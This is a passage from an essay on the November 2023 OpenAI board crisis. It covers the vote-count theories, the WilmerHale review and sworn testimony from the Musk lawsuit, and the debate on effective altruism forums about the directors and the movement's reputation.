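The remaining explanation was dishonesty, the reason the board had given. The four directors repeated it in a memo to staff on Sunday, writing that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They still gave no example, and the employees complained in their letter that they had never received written evidence. The EA Forum commenter titotal observed that boards usually give a bland reason for a departure, such as a difference of vision, and reasoned that this board either had a clear-cut case or had mishandled the matter.

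Another possibility, which Mowshowitz suggested in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023), is that the directors had many small examples but no decisive one. If they had published ten, readers would have judged the list by its weakest item.

### The count of votes

*The Battle of the Board* mainly argued that the two sides had been fighting for control. On 21 November the New York Times had reported that Altman rebuked Toner over an academic paper in which she compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and that senior leaders, including Sutskever, later discussed whether to remove her from the board. In a comment that Willison reproduced the next day, the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote that this mattered because of the board's votes.

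With six directors, a majority took four votes, and Altman could count on at most three: his own, Brockman's and Sutskever's. If Toner had left the board first, there would have been five directors, and the same three votes would have been a majority. The three men could then have filled the empty seats with people who agreed with Altman, giving him lasting control of the only body that could dismiss him. Gwern thought this also explained why the directors had failed to agree on new members.

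Some of the premises were public by then. The names of the six directors were known, and all four who removed Altman had signed the Sunday memo. The Times had described Altman's complaint about Toner and the discussion of removing her. But Gwern inferred that Altman wanted her seat to gain a majority, and that Sutskever would have voted with him to fill the vacancies.

A LessWrong commenter also pointed out that Altman lacked the votes to expel Toner. Expelling her would have required a majority, and even with Sutskever's vote he would have had only a 3–3 tie. The commenter found nothing about ties in the bylaws. One suggestion was that Toner couldn't vote on her own removal, which would make it 3–2, but someone objected that under such a rule a divided board would immediately start to shrink. A better answer was that Altman didn't need a vote, because he could use the paper to press Toner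 to resign or to persuade one of her allies that she should.

Others asked why the four-person majority hadn't appointed more directors, or removed Altman from the board but kept him as chief executive. Mowshowitz replied that appointing more directors would amount to a vote of no confidence and leave Altman able to retaliate. Another commenter doubted that there was a stable majority, since Sutskever changed sides within three days and D'Angelo seemed to have helped negotiate Altman's return. The commenter thought that four people with different concerns had briefly agreed.

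Magazine reporting in December confirmed part of the control theory. Time reported that Altman had told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. Two people familiar with the discussions said that this was untrue, and that the episode was one of several and had not prompted the firing. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board.

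### The investigation and the sworn testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. After reviewing 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published. A LessWrong commenter had predicted that OpenAI would withhold the full report (85%) and that Altman would regain his seat (60%). The commenter called the review a whitewash because it covered only the events around the firing.

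Much better evidence came from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, brought over the company's shift towards profit. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025, and a LessWrong member posted the released pages as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever had sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". Forum members had guessed this reason when they wondered why nobody had given Altman a hearing.

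The evidence in the memo was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He also included a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever she heard this from Lightcap, but Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people named as witnesses, and when the lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He did not think the other directors had discussed speaking to them either. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

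Murati supported the central accusation in testimony the court heard in May 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". So two senior executives who had signed the letter demanding his return said under oath that he had misled people. Toner told the court that the board fired Altman for a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which she said hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

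Altman disputed this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Whether he lied is still disputed, but it is about as well established as it could be without the full WilmerHale report that the four directors removed him because they believed he was untrustworthy.

Some of Altman's alleged dishonesty concerned safety, as Chancey had suggested on the second day. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model, needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. Toner had also accused Altman, in a 2024 podcast, of giving directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But Sutskever's example was second-hand, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the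 review or whether Altman had opposed it. This evidence is compatible with Shear's carefully worded sentence. It gives little support to the idea that the board fired Altman to slow AI down, and even less to the Reddit account, in which a product launch was the deciding event.

The witnesses differ about who began the process that led to the firing. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever approached her. Sutskever said he wrote the memo because the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots. Both accounts can be true if he first raised his concerns in conversation. The Verge (2026) reported that by some accounts Murati had more or less begun the internal discussion and had passed much of the material to Sutskever, although she publicly supported Altman's return.

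Sutskever also testified that he had supported removing Toner "at least at one point" and had discussed it with Altman, so it is reasonable to think Altman counted him as an ally. But Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Before three directors left in 2023, the board had nine members, and the four who fired Altman would have been one vote short of a majority.

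According to a widely read LessWrong explanation, Sutskever changed sides on 15 November, after he saw executives discuss distancing the company from EA. The deposition makes it implausible that his opposition began then. It also means that Toner's removal would not have given Altman a safe majority, because Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo would still have been three of five directors. But it would have left Altman's opponents more vulnerable if one of them wavered, since losing one vote would have given his side control of a five-member board, rather than the tie it would have produced with six. Gwern was probably right about what Altman stood to gain from Toner's departure, but wrong if he took Sutskever's vote for granted.

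The deposition is also evidence against another theory from that week, that the board had dismissed Altman in order to merge with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a merger proposal, but he placed it on the weekend after the firing and said the talks were extremely brief. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, although he recalled the other directors being more receptive. The board could not have removed Altman without Sutskever's vote, so a merger is unlikely to have been its shared plan.

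Sutskever's reversal is also easier to understand now. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever disagreed. A LessWrong commenter had guessed that he changed course to save what he could once the staff threatened to leave. Money is another possible motive. Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

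The trial ended without a ruling on any of this. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

### The argument over judging early

EA Forum members had been arguing since the first weekend about how much to say before the facts were known. On 19 November titotal wrote that, if Lightcap's account was true, the board had "taken a shot without any ammunition". Siebe Rozendal answered that it was too early to judge and that the directors probably had reasons for acting so unusually. Another member had already called the directors' behaviour "grossly unprofessional". Five days later a commenter named Pablo replied that there had been no evidence for this criticism when it was made, and that it now looked wrong. Pablo was right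 about the evidence then available, but Sutskever has since admitted to unchecked claims and a rushed process, which makes the criticism more reasonable.

JWS was the clearest case of someone judging too quickly. On 20 November JWS wrote that Shear had accepted the job without knowing even roughly why the board had acted, but withdrew the claim after Joshua Blake quoted Shear's statement to the contrary. JWS also withdrew a remark that the board had been negotiating with Altman, after another member suggested that this was probably false news or spin from Altman's supporters. That retraction may have been unnecessary, since a New York Times report quoted in the same thread described 48 hours of "furious negotiations".

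John Halstead told JWS that they were over-responding to bad information and kept having to walk back claims. JWS conceded that they had been "a bit trigger-happy", but objected that two corrections hardly amounted to "keep having to", and announced a break from the thread and perhaps from the forum. In *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023), another commenter took Altman's move to Microsoft as a sign of bad motives. After someone suggested that Altman might be trying to stop OpenAI from falling apart, the commenter marked the comment as one they no longer felt confident about.

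JWS did not retract the complaint that the board was losing support by staying silent. The complaint has held up well, although the directors had reasons to keep quiet, including legal advice. A LessWrong commenter noticed that public opinion shifted visibly whenever a plausible account of the firing appeared, and thought the board could have achieved far more by confirming one.

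## Toner, McCauley and the reputation of effective altruism

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the four directors who fired Altman, and both lost their seats when he returned. They also had the clearest ties to effective altruism, a movement still recovering from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX a year earlier. EA Forum members argued about how well the two had done their job and how much the affair would harm EA.

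### How the two directors joined

EA's formal link with OpenAI began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017), the movement's largest funder, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal because it expected a role in a leading developer's decisions to do more good than the money itself. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with its own aims, though it expected some disagreements.

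Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. The grant had critics from the start. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, which also appeared on LessWrong, that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from people who cared about safety.

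Toner, an Australian researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. By 2023 she was a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Oliver Habryka was "reasonably confident" that she had taken Karnofsky's seat. But Gwern had contacted Open Philanthropy and confirmed that its control of the seat had lapsed after the first three years.

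McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was also on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several prominent EA organisations. Forum members knew much less about her. In the *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, Siebe Rozendal asked how she had become an OpenAI director and got no answer. Another EA Forum member said they knew almost nothing about her views on AI safety.

The other two directors who voted to fire Altman were harder to classify. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes the news site Semafor, which counted three of the six board members as having "deep ties" to EA. An EA Forum commenter objected that D'Angelo had no such ties. Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that D'Angelo did have business ties to Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was on the board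 of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

Gwern also rejected the EA label for the four, but thought that Sutskever had always worried about catastrophic AI, and recalled a conversation from around 2017 in which Sutskever had not dismissed the dangers. Ryan Carey, who had met Sutskever in about 2018, remembered him as excited that his next idea would create AGI and not much interested in safety. They agreed that Sutskever was worried by 2023, when he took charge of Superalignment. There was little evidence of D'Angelo's views. Gwern thought his few public remarks showed concern, while Nick K. had a "weak impression" from D'Angelo's Twitter feed that he was somewhat enthusiastic about AI.

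The dates mattered to an argument about whether Altman had knowingly filled the board with people who feared AI, and so had chosen to be constrained by them. Carey doubted this, and thought the worried directors came close to a majority only because others had left and Sutskever had turned against Altman. Linch replied that the three directors who left in 2023 might not have been Altman's allies either, and thought it more than 50% likely that at least one of them would have opposed removing Toner.

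### Toner's paper on signals

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for policymakers on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender would suffer if it failed to follow through. A company that publicly commits to testing its models, for example, sends a costly signal, because breaking the commitment would damage its reputation. Most of the paper was about governments, but one of its three case studies dealt with companies that release language models.

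In that case study, the co-authors wrote that researchers had received the GPT-4 system card well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They viewed Anthropic more favorably because it had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, which showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

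Altman rebuked Toner in an email. According to Futurism, he told her that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner answered that she had written it for academics, and later told the board that she wished she had phrased some of it better. The quarrel predated the paper. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) reported that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year.

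Some LessWrong members thought that even a rebuke went too far, because the nonprofit's mission required it to allow criticism. Another member strongly disagreed and could not imagine any board tolerating a member who criticised the organisation in public. This commenter argued that Toner had a vote in one of the few rooms where decisions about AI safety were made, and that in return she should make her criticisms there. That argument would be convincing at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to the charity's mission, and a mild comparison with a competitor in a policy paper did not obviously conflict with it.

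The paper's account of Anthropic has since received some support. In February 2026, NDTV reported that Dario Amodei said Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it for fear of starting a race. Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting it this way. A LessWrong commenter suspected that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude anyway, and put the chance that this was a large part of why OpenAI built ChatGPT at about 30%. If that is right, Anthropic did hold back, but this did little to prevent the race.

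### The case against the directors, and the replies

Many EA Forum members thought the directors lacked the skills their position required. titotal wrote that they didn't seem to realise they had to act like the board of any other billion-dollar company, by warning partners about big decisions and persuading the public to support them. "Often norms and customs happen for a reason," titotal added. Another commenter listed the results of the board's actions, including losing the support of Sutskever and about 95% of the staff, and doubted that Toner and McCauley were suitable directors for any significant organisation.

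Gwern replied that the directors were in a weak position, since they "only ever had the power that Altman gave them". They might, with reason, have expected more support inside the company. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* reports that Toner later said on a podcast that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and had said he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI. These complaints make the firing look less reckless, but they don't excuse the failure to find out whether the executives would repeat them in public.

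One commenter speculated that the directors had planned all of it, knowing they could not keep Altman out but firing him to gain leverage to negotiate a safety-conscious board. The commenter soon came to think this unlikely, partly because the staff would have gone to Microsoft if OpenAI had collapsed, which the directors would have wanted to prevent.

Others objected to judging the board on so little information. Jelle Donders reasoned that the directors "must have thought things through in detail" and might know something crucial that outsiders did not. Sutskever later described the process as rushed, which makes that inference look too generous. By 22 November, when OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return, another member found it very hard to tell whether more information was coming or the board was "pleading no-contest in the court of public opinion".

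The directors' defenders appealed to the board's duty. On Larks's thread, a member called andrewpei was glad that the directors had acted if they believed Altman was taking OpenAI in an unsafe direction, and that something other than "shareholder value" was guiding AI development. Fermi–Dirac Distribution called this short-sighted because Altman could easily start another company. Greg Colbourn answered that even a few months' delay could be critical if AGI was imminent, because governments might use the time to regulate.

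The duty argument also explains Toner's much-quoted remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Robison (2023) summarises Toner's account of the exchange in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*. An OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once, which she considered an "intimidation tactic". Her reply was reasonable for a director of a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, but it was disastrous publicity.

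One commenter said that "we at least were the good guys", referring more to people worried about AI safety than to EA itself. Another replied that nobody yet had a clear enough picture to say so, and that good intentions did not make up for how the board had treated OpenAI's other stakeholders. The second commenter was willing to call the directors good guys "as concerned humans" but bad guys "as board members".

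### Wei Dai's criticism and Gwern's answer

On 2 December Wei Dai criticised EA's whole relationship with Altman. In Dai's view, EA gave Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat before it had strong grounds to trust him. People in the movement then mostly refrained from criticising OpenAI, and Toner even apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. Finally, the directors fired Altman without warning or a chance to defend himself. Dai was unsure whether the lesson was to play politics better or to be more principled and play politics less.

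Gwern's answer received 117 karma, against 17 for Dai's comment. Gwern argued that OpenAI was largely Altman's creation, so the usual question of how EA had let him take it over was backwards. Altman had cofounded OpenAI and helped fund it, had designed the structure that put a charity in control, and had turned down shares he could easily have taken. He could also have covered Open Philanthropy's $30 million himself. Someone scheming for control would hardly have done all this, Gwern reasoned, so the directors had good reason to assume Altman was sincere. Gwern thought Altman had been sincere until OpenAI became enormously valuable and he developed "giver's remorse".

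Dai offered two explanations for the change. Altman might have set up the board because he did not trust his future self, or he might have gained status by seeming careful in the early years and by moving fast later. Dai thought the directors could have prepared in either case, by asking for stronger safeguards while Altman was still willing to grant them or by hiring experts in corporate politics. They could also have pressed OpenAI to let past and present employees criticise it publicly, so that outsiders would know why a group had left to found Anthropic.

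Gwern explained why the directors trusted Altman, but not why EA had tied its reputation to his company. Dai's suggestion about employees was the most practical. It would have taken little effort in 2019, and it might have given the directors a public record to point to in November 2023. The complaint that the directors acted without warning is weaker, because they had reason to think Altman would use any warning to stop them.

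Another member, chinscratch, thought Altman had turned against EA mainly out of self-interest, but suggested that he might also have done so because he had come to see it as badly flawed. chinscratch complained that EAs tended either to flatter OpenAI or to condemn it, and that few engaged with it in technical detail. That was unfair to LessWrong, at least, where members had spent much of July on the details of Leike's plan.

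### The thread title

The news of Altman's return started an argument about whether it should matter that the directors were EAs. Fermi–Dirac Distribution (2023) originally wrote in the title of *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO "in principle"* that the EAs were out of the board. A commenter objected that this was tribal, since nobody knew what had happened. Another replied that the title was literally true and was relevant to the forum because both directors also helped run important EA organisations.

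Fermi–Dirac Distribution changed the title after learning that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, had said in 2017 that he liked EA. Few people were happy with the change. One member thought the original wording implied that EA wanted "some of our own on the inside", when any sensible director concerned about safety would do. Someone else proposed giving the two names instead. Another commenter pointed to press reports that OpenAI executives had discussed getting EAs off the board, so the disputed phrase was close to how the executives had described their aim.

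The directors' ties to EA therefore mattered to their opponents inside the company, but they do little to explain why the board acted. Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman were outside the movement, and all four gave his dishonesty as their reason.

Commenters in the same thread argued more briefly about whether the directors' sex mattered, because the two EAs were also the only women on the board. One member asked whether powerful men had resisted a woman's authority. The comment received 69 votes, which almost exactly cancelled out and left it with a score of 1. One reply called the idea a "grotesque calumny", given that OpenAI had appointed both women. Another commenter guessed that sex and EA had each played a small part, and that a director's willingness to disagree with Altman mattered most.

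### The backlash in the press and the industry

The firing came at a bad time for EA. Two weeks earlier, a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and the movement's best-known donor, of fraud. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the two events on 20 November and called it "a safe bet" that the affair would make EA even less popular. Forbes' *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* blamed the crisis on the movement's influence in Silicon Valley, and Semafor wrote that EA's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms".

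Technology executives were harsher. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an EA coup, the board had "torched $80B of value". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the head of Cohere, another AI company, had criticised the movement's "self righteousness" in a letter to staff. These people had money or a competing business at stake, and Armstrong's criticism applied only if there had been an EA coup, which later evidence gives little reason to believe. But they were also the people EA needed to persuade to gain influence inside AI companies.

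Forum members quickly noticed the hostility. JWS warned on 18 November that EA might face a "hostile atmosphere" in Silicon Valley, which had once been unusually friendly to it. Henry Stanley expected a lot of damage to EA's reputation if the board did not explain itself. Donders found the crisis predictable, having long worried that EA projects that relied on a few well-placed people and operated with little openness would backfire in this way.

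Nick Laing suggested that the break could have a benefit, though he did not claim that this was likely. If working from inside AI companies had been the wrong strategy all along, the break might push EAs to oppose the companies openly, which could do more to slow dangerous development and would bring EAs closer to public opinion. Linch similarly concluded that people worried about AI should be honest with the public and choose technical projects with little internal politics, because organisational politics was "not really our (or at least my) strong suit".

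### What the surveys measured

The best evidence on opinion within EA is a Rethink Priorities survey of 398 community members, conducted between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 in late 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed. The fall of 0.22 is small, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.41, and it covers a year in which EA had other scandals.

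Of the 304 respondents who explained what dissatisfied them, 13% (about 40 people) named FTX as a very important reason and 4% (about 12) named the OpenAI board. Moss and colleagues warned that recent events were probably easier to recall, which should have inflated the OpenAI figure, since the firing was only weeks old. But people who had left the movement in disgust were unlikely to fill in the survey. In Rethink Priorities' full survey for 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, against 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020, a difference that was not statistically significant.

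Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism (EA). *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) surveyed 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term invented for the survey. Based on respondents' explanations of effective altruism, *Pulse 2024* estimated that between 1% and 2% really knew of it, no more than before FTX failed. Of the 39 respondents who passed the stricter test of awareness, nine mentioned FTX. All nine had a negative view of EA, and they made up more than half of those in the group who did.

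*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, again found that 1% to 2% knew of EA. Of those, 65% to 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably. Those who had heard of FTX rated EA lower. Among people new to EA who read a short description of it, 57% responded positively, down from 64% in the first wave.

Neither round can show how the board crisis affected public opinion, because both came after it and the published results link negative views only to FTX. The national average may also be the wrong thing to measure. A commenter under the first set of results thought surveys of people in technology and policy would matter more. Moss agreed that they would be valuable but said they would need separate funding. Without such surveys, the claim that the firing ruined EA's reputation in Silicon Valley depends on executives' statements and forum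 members' impressions.

### What the two directors said afterwards

When Toner left the board, she wrote that the directors were "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and had acted because they could not supervise the company. On the podcast in May 2024, she said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but that after years of this all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). McCauley has said much less in public. The same month, she and Toner argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments had to regulate them.

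Some people with old connections to EA now avoid the name. In the Rethink Priorities survey from the weeks after the firing, 31% of members said they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife, told Wired in March 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated.
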